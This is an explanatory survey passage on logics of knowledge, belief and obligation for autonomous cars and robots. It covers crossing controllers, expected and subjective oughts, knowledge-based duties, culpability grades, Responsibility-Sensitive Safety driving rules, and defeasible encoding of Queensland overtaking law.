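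For example, suppose a car has to work out its average acceleration and can observe its position, its speed and the time. Because its position readings are unreliable in rain, speed and time are the only minimal sufficient set of observations. If the car knows that it will not rain, position and time are also enough. An engineer could use this to leave out the speed sensor, but the car would then depend on the weather forecast being right.

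A belief can pass the test without being true. Rakow describes a version of the turning example in which A is always wrong about B's colour and still performs as well as if it knew the truth. Rakow sees allowing false beliefs as useful because simple beliefs take less memory and computing power. However, a false belief that is harmless in the ground-truth model may be dangerous on a real road that differs from the model. Engineers can force the beliefs closer to the model by adding to the knowledge base, but Rakow leaves the question of how far reality may differ from the model to future work.

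### Braking distances that a car cannot see

A car may also perceive everything correctly but lack a fact it needs. Schwammberger (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge in Autonomous Urban Traffic Manoeuvres*, studies this problem at crossings, using Urban Multi-lane Spatial Logic. This logic has no belief operator. Its formulas describe which car occupies which stretch of road:

- re(c), a reservation, is the space that car c takes up, including its braking distance.
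- cl(c), a claim, is the space that c wants to use next, much like a turn signal.
- ⟨p⟩ means that p holds somewhere in the part of the road under consideration.

The safety requirement is ¬∃c (c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨re(ego) ∧ re(c)⟩), where "ego" is the car whose controller we are studying. It forbids any overlap between ego's reservation and another car's. Two cars can therefore violate it without touching if one enters the other's braking distance.

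A sensor function determines how much ego perceives of every other car. *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (2015) explains that this function is a parameter, so designers can compare different levels of knowledge. With perfect knowledge, ego perceives other cars' braking distances. With imperfect knowledge, it knows its own braking distance but perceives only the positions and physical sizes of other cars.

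Suppose that car A is about to turn at a crossing and car B is approaching from another road. B has not arrived yet, but it is going so fast that its braking distance already extends into the crossing. To A, the crossing looks free. A does not try to estimate B's braking distance. It uses the longest distance that any car could need only to decide which oncoming cars it should ask. Schwammberger's controller then works as follows:

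1. A claims every part of the crossing on its path, and withdraws the claim if it overlaps with anything A can see.
2. A looks along all the roads that meet at the crossing for "helpers", which are cars on the crossing or approaching it.
3. If there are no helpers, A reserves its path and goes. Otherwise it broadcasts a list of the parts it wants.
4. Each helper compares this list with its own claims and reservations, which include its braking distance, and answers yes or no. While it is helping A, it refuses any third car that wants the same parts.
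5. A enters only if every helper it has seen answers yes in time. If one refuses or stays silent, A withdraws its claim and tries again later.

Because A treats silence as a refusal, a lost reply delays it but does not endanger it. Schwammberger describes the controller as safe, but gives only the idea of a proof and leaves the rest to future work. The cars can also deadlock, each waiting for another. All of them must be fully autonomous, since the model has no human drivers.

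The weak point is step 3. If a parked van hides B and no other car is near, A finds no helpers and enters without asking. It would be safer to broadcast a request before every crossing, even one that looks empty, so that a hidden car could object.

### Errors that these logics leave out

The spatial logic can also allow for small measurement errors. Ody (2017), in *Monitoring of Traffic Manoeuvres with Imprecise Information*, checks recordings of motorway traffic in which positions may be wrong by up to δ, and the times of claims and reservations by up to ε. A recording is robustly safe if the safety formula holds in every sequence of events within these limits. For positions, this works like a knowledge operator, because whatever holds throughout the range is true if the error is at most δ. But positive introspection fails, since two positions that are each within δ of a third may be 2δ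 apart.

The approaches differ in what they allow to be wrong or missing:

| | May be wrong or missing | Must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Ahrenbach | the pilot's beliefs about the aircraft | the safety precondition of each action, and the assumption that pilots do only what they believe is safe |
| Rakow | observations, built-in rules and beliefs | the model of the world and of how the sensors fail |
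| Schwammberger | other cars' braking distances | other cars' positions, sizes and answers |
| Ody | positions and times, within fixed limits | which cars are present and which lanes they claim or reserve |

None of them can express a failure that involves something missing from the model. In Schwammberger's logic only cars occupy the road, so a crossing with a child on it counts as free. Rakow's method can include children, and cameras that fail to detect them, but only if an engineer thinks to add them.

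These logics also cannot express how likely an error is. They represent a camera that misses one pedestrian in ten the same way as one that misses one in a million, as a camera that may miss a pedestrian. Rakow treats the environment as an opponent that may always make the worst choice. If the model allows the camera to miss someone at any time, the car may never be able to guarantee a safe crossing, however rare such errors are, but if the model leaves these errors out, the test ignores them. Engineers need probabilities as well as beliefs to set an acceptable error rate for a sensor.

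## Duties of agents that lack information

Probabilities also affect what an agent ought to do. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) discusses a rescue in which floodwater threatens ten miners. The miners are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, but the rescuers do not know which and have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block neither, the water splits between the shafts and drowns only the miner lowest down. The table shows how many miners survive.

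| | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

It seems clear that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. It also seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B, which contradicts the first judgement.

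Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by denying that modus ponens, the inference from "if p then q" and p to q, is always valid. Their account makes every "ought" relative to a body of information, according to Caso's (2026) *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*. Another response distinguishes an objective ought, which depends on where the miners are, from a subjective ought, which depends on what the rescuers know. Spencer (2021) points out in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* that the rescuers then subjectively ought to do something they know is objectively wrong.

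### Objective and subjective oughts

Horty's dominance ought is objective because it compares the histories open to the agent at the actual moment. Putting "agent i knows that" in front of it does not produce a good subjective ought. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, explain why with three puzzles from Horty. In each, an agent may bet on whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails, or decline to bet. A correct bet pays €10 and a wrong one pays nothing. The puzzles differ only in what the agent gets for declining.

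| Payment for declining | What the agent knows it objectively ought to do | What it subjectively ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | bet | no duty either way |
| €10 | no duty either way | decline |
| nothing | win | bet, but with no duty to win |

The middle column gives poor guidance. In the first puzzle, the agent knows it ought to bet because the correct bet is the best action whichever way the coin lies, but it doesn't know which bet is correct. In the second, declining is as good as winning and carries no risk, yet the agent has no duty to decline. In the third, the agent knows it ought to win but doesn't know how.

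Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, add action types to the logic, so that "bet heads" is the same type of action whether it wins or loses. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that, in Horty's version, agents cannot know which action they are performing. They define the subjective ought without types, an idea they first proposed in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (2018):

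1. For each action, find its counterparts at every moment the agent considers possible. These are the histories that the agent cannot distinguish from those in the action itself.
2. Compare actions moment by moment. Action K′ subjectively dominates K if, at every such moment, every counterpart of K′ is at least as good as every counterpart of K, and the reverse is not true.
3. Keep the actions that no other action subjectively dominates.
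4. The agent subjectively ought to see to it that p if all these actions guarantee p at every moment it considers possible.

The models must meet two conditions. The own-action condition requires that an agent cannot distinguish between histories in the same choice, so it knows no more about the future than its own action guarantees. The uniformity condition requires that if an agent cannot tell two moments apart, every history through one has an indistinguishable counterpart through the other. Together, these conditions give the agent the same actions at moments it cannot tell apart. Otherwise, step 2 might have nothing to compare. They also ensure that an agent can knowingly do whatever it subjectively ought to do.

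Under this ought, the rescuers in the miners case still have no subjective duty to block neither shaft, because no action dominates another. Blocking A is best if the miners are in A, blocking B is best if they are in B, and blocking neither is better than blocking the wrong shaft. To derive that duty, we need to consider how likely the miners are to be in each shaft.

### The expected ought

An agent has an expected ought to ensure p if every action with the highest expected value guarantees p. In the merging example, the dominance ought is silent if yielding is worth 8 when car B keeps its speed and 7 when B slows, while merging is worth 0 and 10. Let q be the probability that B keeps its speed. The expected values are:

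- Yielding: 8q + 7(1 − q) = 7 + q
- Merging: 0q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 10q

Merging is better when 10 − 10q > 7 + q, or when q is below 3/11 (about 27%). Above 3/11, car A ought to yield. At exactly 3/11 the actions tie, and A has no duty to do either.

A safety specification should not accept this trade as it stands. If q is 25%, A has a duty to merge even though one such merge in four ends in a crash. This happens because these values make a crash only 10 points worse than a smooth merge. If a crash is worth −c instead of 0, the threshold becomes 3/(11 + c), which is about 0.3% when c is 1,000 and about three in a million when c is one million. The expected ought therefore depends on how bad a crash is, but for any value of c, A has a duty to risk a crash to save time if the probability of a crash is low enough.

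The expected ought is defensible because no car can drive without taking some risk, and because the dominance ought permits A to merge even if q is 90%. The greater worry is that the car may estimate q wrongly. If it puts q at 0.1% when it is really 10%, it may fulfil its expected ought and still crash often. It seems safer to set a maximum probability of collision as a separate requirement, test the car's estimates against driving records, and use expected value only to choose among the actions that stay below the maximum.

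Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, define an expected ought in stit logic and apply it to a fatal mistake. An anaesthetist must decide whether to sedate a patient for urgent surgery. Sedation is worth 1 if the patient's stomach is empty and −1 if it is full, because sedation will then kill the patient. Withholding sedation is worth 0. The patient has eaten, but an error in the chart leads the anaesthetist to think an empty stomach is much more likely. If she assigns probability r to an empty stomach, sedation has an expected value of r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1, which is positive whenever r is above one half.

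She therefore has an expected duty to sedate the patient, although objectively she ought to withhold the drug. The subjective ought requires neither action. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen treat her expected duty as a good reason to excuse her. This is convincing because she had good grounds for her belief, but the logic allows any probabilities, even unfounded ones, so an investigator has to check separately what her belief was based on.

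The formula also uses the probability of each situation given the agent's own action, which can produce strange duties. Suppose sedation is worth 2 on an empty stomach, withholding is worth 1, and both are worth 0 on a full one. Sedation is then never worse than withholding and sometimes better. But if the anaesthetist considers an empty stomach 10% likely given that she sedates and 90% likely given that she doesn't, the expected values are 0.2 and 0.9, so under the formula she ought to withhold the drug. Her choice cannot change what the patient has already eaten, so a designer should give such facts the same probability whatever the agent does.

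### Deontic Action Model Logic

Cignarale's Deontic Action Model Logic derives an expected ought from the product update of dynamic epistemic logic. It works as follows:

1. Give each world a natural number that measures how desirable it is.
2. List the actions open to one agent at a decision point, each with a precondition, and use them as the events in a product update.
3. The agent can tell its own actions apart, so the updated model splits into a separate part for each action. An action's expected deontic value is the average desirability of the worlds that the agent considers possible in its part.
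4. O_i(α | p), "agent i ought to perform α under condition p", is true if p holds after α and no other action at the decision point has a higher expected deontic value.

The miners example has six worlds, one for each combination of location (A or B) and number of survivors (10, 0 or 9). A world's desirability is its number of survivors. An action's precondition here describes the action's results rather than what it requires. The precondition of "block A" is that the miners are in A and ten survive, or that they are in B and none do. The average desirability of these two worlds is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. Blocking B also averages 5, and blocking neither averages 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

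If the rescuers learn that the miners are in A, an update removes the worlds where the miners are in B. The averages become 10, 0 and 9, so they ought to block A. We can therefore read the puzzle's conditional statements as describing what the rescuers ought to do once they know where the miners are.

However, we cannot write this as O(block A | miners in A), because the condition does not restrict which worlds count toward the average. Before the rescuers learn the location, this formula is false even if the miners are in A. The logic's axiom for conditions containing "not" also needs repair, because it omits the requirement that the action has the highest expected value. As printed, the axiom can make blocking A obligatory on condition that the miners are not in B, which is false under the definition.

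Cignarale also assumes that all the worlds an agent considers possible are equally likely. Blocking shaft A should become the best choice once the rescuers are more than 90% confident that the miners are in it, but the logic can represent such confidence only by duplicating some worlds. Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities, permissions and prohibitions to future work. The logic also does not cover simultaneous actions, so to model the merging example we would have to treat B's choice as already settled but unknown to A.

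Ties can also produce conflicting duties. If the rescuers had to block one shaft, blocking A and blocking B would both average 5. They would then have a duty to block each shaft but only enough sandbags for one. The expected ought in stit logic avoids this conflict because it requires only what all the best actions guarantee.

### Duties that begin with knowledge

In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan make knowledge a condition for having a duty. They call an action good if every best continuation of events includes it. An agent is obliged to perform the action only if it knows the action is good. In one example, Uma is a doctor whose neighbour Sam is ill. She has no duty to treat him until his daughter Ann tells her he is ill. Ann has a duty to tell her, because Uma treats Sam in all the best continuations and will do so only if she knows he is ill. This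 reasoning assumes that Ann is truthful, that Uma does what she ought to do, and that both facts are common knowledge.

New information can create a knowledge-based duty but never cancel one, because an agent that learns more has fewer possibilities left to consider. Pacuit and colleagues therefore add default duties, which depend only on the most plausible of these possibilities. Suppose Uma is about to give a patient the usual drug, and only a nurse knows that the patient is allergic to it. The nurse has a duty to tell Uma about the allergy, and Uma has a default duty to give the drug until the nurse tells her. *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (2021) extends a logic of knowledge-based duties to model such changes as they happen.

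Cignarale gives a similar example with numbers. One drug works almost 100% of the time in patients who aren't allergic to it, but never in patients who are. Another works 40% of the time in all patients. Alice, who chooses the drug, thinks there is a 50% chance that the patient is allergic, so the first drug has about a 50% chance of working and she ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Bethany tells Alice, the chances become 0% and 40%, and Alice ought to give the second drug.

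Cignarale concludes that Bethany ought to inform Alice, but this duty follows only from the added condition that Alice must know about the allergy. Bethany's expected value is 20 whether or not she speaks, because the calculation leaves open which drug Alice will give. Pacuit and colleagues settle what the other agent will do by assuming that agents act on their duties.

Knowledge-based duties can also fail to arise when several agents know the same thing. Suppose five drones spot a swimmer in trouble, and one report is enough to bring help. Some drone sends a report in every best continuation, but no particular drone does so in all of them, so no drone has a duty to report. Pacuit and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why neighbours who reportedly saw the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964 did not call the police. A drone operator can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which drone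 reports first.

### Duties to find out

If ignorance removes duties, a designer can free a robot from its duties by removing its sensors. A robot without a smoke detector would rarely have a duty to raise the alarm. Pacuit and colleagues recognise this problem in the case of a hospital, which is not excused just because its staff don't know that a patient is having a heart attack. The hospital must have procedures that keep its staff informed, but Pacuit and colleagues' logic does not cover the duty to set up these procedures.

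Duties to know something are easy to formalize badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* gives the example of a guard who ought to know that someone is robbing the bank. Knowledge implies truth, so in standard deontic logic (SDL) it follows that someone ought to be robbing the bank. Similarly, "the robot ought to know that a patient has fallen" implies that a patient ought to have fallen.

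A better requirement is that the robot ought to know whether a patient has fallen, O[i cstit: X(K_i fallen ∨ K_i ¬fallen)], where ∨ means "or". This implies only that a patient ought either to have fallen or not to have fallen, which is harmless. The requirement also applies before the robot has any sign of a fall, so the designer has to provide a way of detecting one.

### Harm done unknowingly

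Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind as well as a guilty act. Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, starts from five grades of culpability in American law. A person may break the law purposefully, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, or may be strictly liable whatever their state of mind. In Broersen's example, a train passenger unknowingly carries a fatal disease and infects the person in the next seat. The passenger could have sat elsewhere, but Broersen holds that there was no guilty act because the passenger did not know what he was doing.

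Suppose the wheels of a hospital delivery robot carry a dangerous germ that its sensors cannot detect. Let p mean "the robot infects nobody". The formula [i xstit: p] means agent i sees to it that p holds at the next moment, and V means there is a violation. Broersen defines each kind of duty by what leads to a violation. For example, the duty to comply knowingly is ∀(¬K_i[i xstit: p] → [i xstit: V]), so the robot commits a violation unless it knowingly ensures that it infects nobody.

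The table shows whether making the delivery breaks each kind of duty. In the first case, the delivery is certain to infect someone, but the robot considers it possible that its wheels are clean.

| The robot commits a violation if it ... | It does not know about the germ | It knows, but a cleaner may disinfect the floor in time | It knows it will infect someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| does not ensure p (strict liability) | yes | yes | yes |
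| ensures ¬p (a weaker strict liability) | yes | no | yes |
| does not knowingly ensure p (recklessly) | yes | yes | yes |
| knows that it does not ensure p (between recklessly and knowingly) | no | yes | yes |
| knowingly ensures ¬p (knowingly) | no | no | yes |

Broersen's formula for recklessness is stricter than the legal idea, which requires awareness of the risk. The robot and the train passenger both violate the formula without suspecting anything. By negative introspection, an agent that does not know an action is safe knows that it does not know this. The logic therefore cannot distinguish an agent that ignores a risk from one that has never thought of it.

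This strictness is useful for robots because the duty to comply knowingly works like the rule that a robot may enter a corridor only if it knows the corridor is clear. The designer must make sure the robot always has an action it knows to be safe, such as cleaning its wheels, because otherwise anything it did would be a violation.

Broersen groups negligence with strict liability, since neither depends on what the agent actually knows. That leaves out the most important question in a negligence case, whether a reasonable designer would have given the robot a way to detect the germ. The logic also omits acting purposefully because it has no operator for goals. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) adds an operator for intention.

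In another set of definitions, an agent breaks a duty only if it also knows that it is committing a violation, so it is bound only by rules that it knows about. This would be a poor choice for robots, because a robot would have no duty to follow a rule that was missing from its rule book.

The earlier theories also disagree about the robot. Suppose delivering is worth 10 with clean wheels and 0 with contaminated ones, and cleaning the wheels first is always worth 8. Objectively, the robot ought to clean them because they are contaminated, so it breaks a duty by delivering. It has no subjective duty to clean them because neither action dominates. Under the expected ought, it has a duty to deliver at once if it considers contamination less than 20% likely. On Pacuit and colleagues' account, it has no duty to clean them because it does not know that cleaning is the better action. An investigator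 can use the objective ought to record that something went wrong, but a controller's duties must depend only on information it has.

### Permission to ensure and permission to admit

An agent may also have to act without knowing what others will do. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* gives the example of a factory that may dump any amount of a pollutant into a river "as long as the fish is not killed". The fish die if the total exceeds 100 grams a day, and a smaller factory upstream may dump up to 60. The first factory may dump up to 40 grams if the rule permits every amount that ensures the fish survive, or up to 100 if it permits every amount that admits of their survival, meaning that survival remains possible.

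Both readings describe strong permission, where every action of a certain kind is permitted. Weak permission requires only that at least one action of that kind is permitted.

| | Strong permission | Weak permission |
|---|---|---|
| To ensure p | every action that guarantees p is permitted | some permitted action guarantees p |
| To admit p | every action that leaves p possible is permitted | some permitted action leaves p possible |

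If a contract obliges the factory to dump at least 30 grams, the factory still has a weak permission to ensure that the fish survive, since it may dump 35. If the contract requires at least 50 grams, the factory has only a weak permission to admit of their survival. The four permissions reduce to two if there is a single agent and its actions are deterministic. Otherwise, none of them can be defined from the others. A model checker can evaluate them in time proportional to the product of the formula's length and the model's size.

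The difference matters for a rule such as "car A may merge as long as there is no collision". A strong permission to admit no collision lets A merge in front of B, because B might slow down. A strong permission to ensure no collision does not by itself let A merge, because merging does not guarantee that outcome. It does not forbid merging either, since it holds even if every action is permitted. A designer who wants to restrict A must add that A may perform only actions that guarantee no collision.

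These permissions also do not depend on what the agent knows. If the hospital robot may make any delivery that ensures it infects nobody, its permission to deliver depends on whether a germ it cannot detect is present. A rule it can follow would permit only deliveries it knows to be safe.

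## Driving rules written as obligations

Someone must decide what careful driving is before a designer can program a car to merge safely, and rival manufacturers need to agree because their cars share the road. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed common rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and wanted an alternative to proving safety by driving test miles. They estimated that human driving leads to about one death per million hours, and that the public would expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. A manufacturer would need to drive about 30 billion test miles to demonstrate this, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

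No rule can keep a car out of all accidents, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. RSS aims instead for cars that never cause an accident. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas list six rules:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not be reckless when you move in front of another car.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing another.
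6. To change lanes, you do not have to wait forever for a perfect gap.

Only the first five appear as rules in the original paper. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas derive the sixth from the paper's warning that a car would block traffic if it changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust. They formalise four of the six, leaving out the rules on visibility and on avoiding accidents as too vague.

### The distance behind the rule

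RSS defines "do not hit someone from behind" through a safe distance. Suppose the rear car drives at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car needs ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate by up to a, and then it brakes by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

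For example, if both cars drive at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 56.5 metres. With no limit on how hard the front car may brake, the last term is zero and the gap grows to 81.5 metres, as if the front car were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what a driver may assume about others.

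When the gap falls below d, the situation is dangerous, and after ρ seconds the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b_min until the gap is safe again. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car uses induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance, and each dangerous period ends without a collision, either at a safe distance or with the rear car at a standstill. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max.

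*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a version of this model in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The prover confirmed that this version has no collisions in the direction of travel.

### From sentences to formulas

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas ignore the distances and formalise the rules in Horty's logic. Let "hit" mean that car A collides with the car ahead. They give two readings of the rule against hitting someone from behind:

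- The strict reading, O[A cstit: ¬hit]: A ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead.
- The refraining reading, O[A cstit: ¬[A dstit: hit]]: A ought to see to it that it does not deliberately ensure a hit.

If a collision becomes inevitable, the strict duty disappears because no action can fulfil it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas like this because the car's aims then update automatically. But over a long stretch of road, hardly anything the car does now guarantees that it will never hit the car ahead. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say the car would then violate the strict rule repeatedly. By their own definitions, however, the duty would be absent rather than violated, which is no better for safety.

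The refraining reading is too weak, like the rule with the misplaced "not" in the merging example. A car two metres behind a lorry at motorway speed complies with it, because the lorry may keep going. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that a faster, lower-level controller could keep the car from colliding, but then the rule adds little to the safety the controller provides.

The original definitions suggest a better formula, O[A cstit: (limit → X can-stop)], where "limit" means that the car ahead brakes no harder than b_max, and "can-stop" means that A can still stop behind that car as long as it keeps to the limit. If A can stop now, it always has an action that fulfils this duty, and it breaks the duty as soon as it gets too close. The induction then extends the guarantee from one step to the whole journey.

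Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write the rule for cutting in as O[A cstit: □((careful ∨ reckless) → ¬reckless)], where the two words stand for careful and reckless cut-ins. This is equivalent to O[A cstit: □¬reckless], so what the rule forbids depends on how "reckless" is defined. Under RSS, two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the sideways distance, each car must stop moving sideways toward the other. By this standard, a car cuts in recklessly if it moves over when the other car is already too close lengthwise and keeps moving toward it.

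### Right of way and the skidding car

Under the RSS rule "right of way is given, not taken", a car may not drive into another that is stuck in the junction, even on a green light. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first express this rule as a prohibition. Let "go" mean that car A drives through the junction, and "way" that everyone else gives A the right of way. A takes the right of way if go ∧ ¬way is true, so the rule is O[A cstit: ¬(go ∧ ¬way)], which is equivalent to O[A cstit: (¬go ∨ way)].

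Suppose A skids on a wet road and will enter the junction whatever it does. All of its optimal actions guarantee "¬go ∨ way". Since ¬go is false on every history, these actions must all guarantee "way". A therefore ought to see to it that everyone else gives way, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas rightly call unreasonable.

They replace the rule with O[A cstit: □(¬granted → ¬go)], where "granted" means that A has been given the right of way. They describe this as a more passive attitude, because A stays out unless others let it go. But "¬granted → ¬go" is equivalent to "¬go ∨ granted", and □ ("always") includes the present. So if A is skidding into the junction, the same proof still gives A a duty to see to it that A has the right of way.

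Independence means that A cannot guarantee that others give way. If they might not, the rule is false during the skid, and nothing follows from it. The problem arises only when an engineer puts the rule into a specification as a formula that must be true at every moment, because the specification then implies that everyone gives way to skidding cars.

We can avoid this by limiting the rule to cars that are able to stay out: ∃[A cstit: ¬go] → O[A cstit: (¬go ∨ granted)]. A skidding car then has no duty under this rule, though it may have broken an earlier duty by driving too fast for the wet road.

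If nobody may take the right of way and nobody has to give it, traffic stops. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a group duty, under which all the cars together ought to see to it that at least one of them has the right of way. But this allows more than one car to have it at once. If cars A and B give way to each other, both may go, and they can collide without breaking either half of the rule. The formula should require that exactly one car at a time has the right of way on each stretch of road where paths cross.

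### Assertive driving as a permission

The sixth rule is a permission. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write it as P([A cstit: ¬[A dstit: wait]]/wants), where "wait" means that A does not go until it has been granted the right of way, and "wants" means that A wants to change lanes. Since a permission is the absence of a contrary duty, the formula means that a car wanting to change lanes has no duty to deliberately ensure that it waits. This is faithful to "you do not have to wait", and it leaves A free to wait anyway. The formula does not specify which assertive manoeuvres are acceptable.

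However, the permission in the sixth rule clashes with the right-of-way rule, which uses the same two statements, "go" and "granted". The right-of-way rule says A must never go without the right of way, which is almost exactly the waiting that the sixth rule says A need not ensure. The formulas avoid contradiction only through details, such as whether the grant must come before A goes or may come at the same moment. To make the permission useful, an engineer would have to separate asking for a gap, for example by signalling and edging closer to the line, from entering the gap.

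### Does RSS let a car facilitate accidents?

Under RSS, a car works out its proper response to each other car separately and then obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call these star-shape calculations. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas infer that a car need not consider accidents between two other cars, and they object that a driver can be at fault for such accidents too. For example, a driver who keeps braking for no reason may make the car behind brake, so that a third car runs into that second car.

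Their argument is as follows. Let "crash" be an accident between two other cars that A can facilitate in this way:

1. [A dstit: crash] means that A facilitates the crash.
2. A refrains from facilitating it if [A dstit: ¬[A dstit: crash]].
3. RSS allows A to refrain from refraining.
4. In stit logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing.
5. RSS therefore allows A to facilitate the crash.

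Step 4 is correct. If only some of A's choices guarantee the crash, A refrains from deliberately ensuring it by making a choice that doesn't guarantee it, and refrains from refraining by making one that does. If all of A's choices guarantee the crash, or none do, A can neither deliberately ensure the crash nor refrain from doing so, and both formulas are false.

Step 1 is the weak point because other drivers also make choices. Suppose A can brake hard or drive on, B follows A and brakes whenever A does, and C follows B and may or may not be paying attention.

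| | C pays attention | C does not |
|---|---|---|
| A brakes hard | no crash | crash |
| A drives on | no crash | no crash |

Braking hard doesn't guarantee a crash, because C may be paying attention. [A dstit: crash] is therefore false on all four histories, including the one where A brakes and C hits B. The formula is true only if A acts so suddenly that nothing B or C can do would prevent the crash. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's proof covers such cases but not their own example of repeated braking.

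We could say instead that A facilitates a crash if it leaves the crash possible when it could have ruled it out: ¬[A cstit: ¬crash] ∧ ∃[A cstit: ¬crash]. This definition fits the table, but it also applies to a car that brakes for a child. A ban on facilitating accidents in this sense would forbid A from braking for anything while C might be distracted. A workable rule has to depend on why A braked.

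Shea-Blymyer and Abbas are still right that RSS has a gap, because its definition of a proper response covers only pairs of cars that include A. The remarks they cite, however, are about how to compute a response and do not mention accidents between others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state a broader aim, that a car should never be part of the cause of an accident. The fifth rule, on avoiding accidents, is also broad enough to include accidents between others, but its mathematical version requires an evasive manoeuvre only if A itself is in danger from a car that has failed to respond properly. RSS would hold C responsible for the crash in the table, because C followed B too closely for its own reaction time.

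*Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to systems that brake on behalf of human drivers. Its guarantees hold when all agents comply with RSS, so they don't cover a crash that happens only if C is inattentive. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logical foundations of RSS, cites two other versions, RSS+ for reducing risks in advance and PURSS for handling uncertain perception.

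### Rules with exceptions

RSS is short because its designers could choose the rules. Traffic law is full of exceptions, which standard deontic logic (SDL) handles badly because a general ban and a permission for a special case contradict each other. Defeasible deontic logic lets a stronger rule defeat a weaker one. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses this logic to encode laws for robots. It describes a theory in the logic as a set of facts, a set of rules and a ranking of the rules. The conclusion of a strict rule (→) always follows, while the conclusion of a defeasible rule (⇒) follows unless a stronger applicable rule conflicts with it.

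Australians drive on the left, and rule 141 of Queensland's road rules forbids drivers to overtake a vehicle on its left. One of several exceptions applies if the vehicle is stationary and the driver can safely pass on that side. In defeasible deontic logic this becomes:

- r1: ⇒ F overtake-left
- r2: stationary, safe ⇒ P overtake-left
- r2 > r1

Rule r1 has no conditions before its arrow, so the ban applies by default. If the facts include "stationary" and "safe", both rules apply, r2 overrides r1, and the driver may overtake on the left. Without the ranking, the logic would yield neither the ban nor the permission, but it would never yield a contradiction. Lawmakers can add an exception without anyone having to rewrite r1.

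The default also determines what happens when information is missing. If the car cannot tell whether the vehicle ahead is stationary, r2 does not apply and the ban stands. This result is cautious only because the general rule is a ban. If a code permits something in general and forbids it near schools, a car that fails to detect the school will treat the action as permitted.

Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues encoded Queensland's overtaking rules by hand, in a paper in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's (2023) *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*. They built a program that uses the encoding to check whether an overtaking manoeuvre is legal and, if it isn't, to explain why. They tested it on eight traffic scenarios. Each scenario had five manoeuvres: one clearly legal, one clearly illegal and three borderline. Ordinary drivers and experts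 judged the same 40 manoeuvres.

| | Agreed on whether it was legal | Agreed on the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear manoeuvres | 84% | 86% |
| Borderline manoeuvres | 59% | 59% |

Bhuiyan and colleagues consider this promising. They think the 59% suggests that the borderline cases really were borderline, which is plausible, but then these cases hardly test the encoding. The 84% is more worrying than it looks, because people disagreed with the program about one time in six on manoeuvres that were supposed to be obvious. We cannot tell from the figures who was wrong, and Bhuiyan and colleagues point out that in Australia only the courts can say authoritatively what a rule means.

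The published encoding contains mistakes that such a test could easily miss. The exception for stationary vehicles requires a marked lane to pass in, although the law mentions none. Under Rule 140, a driver must not overtake without a clear view and enough room to do so safely. One version of the encoding puts a "not" in both the prohibition and the act, so the formula, read literally, forbids drivers from not overtaking and thus obliges every driver to overtake by default.

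### Crossing a solid line to pass a cyclist

Ranking rules is harder when two of them conflict and neither is an exception to the other. Suppose a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. It can wait behind, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the line and leave plenty of room. Engineers and logicians have developed several ways to handle such conflicts.

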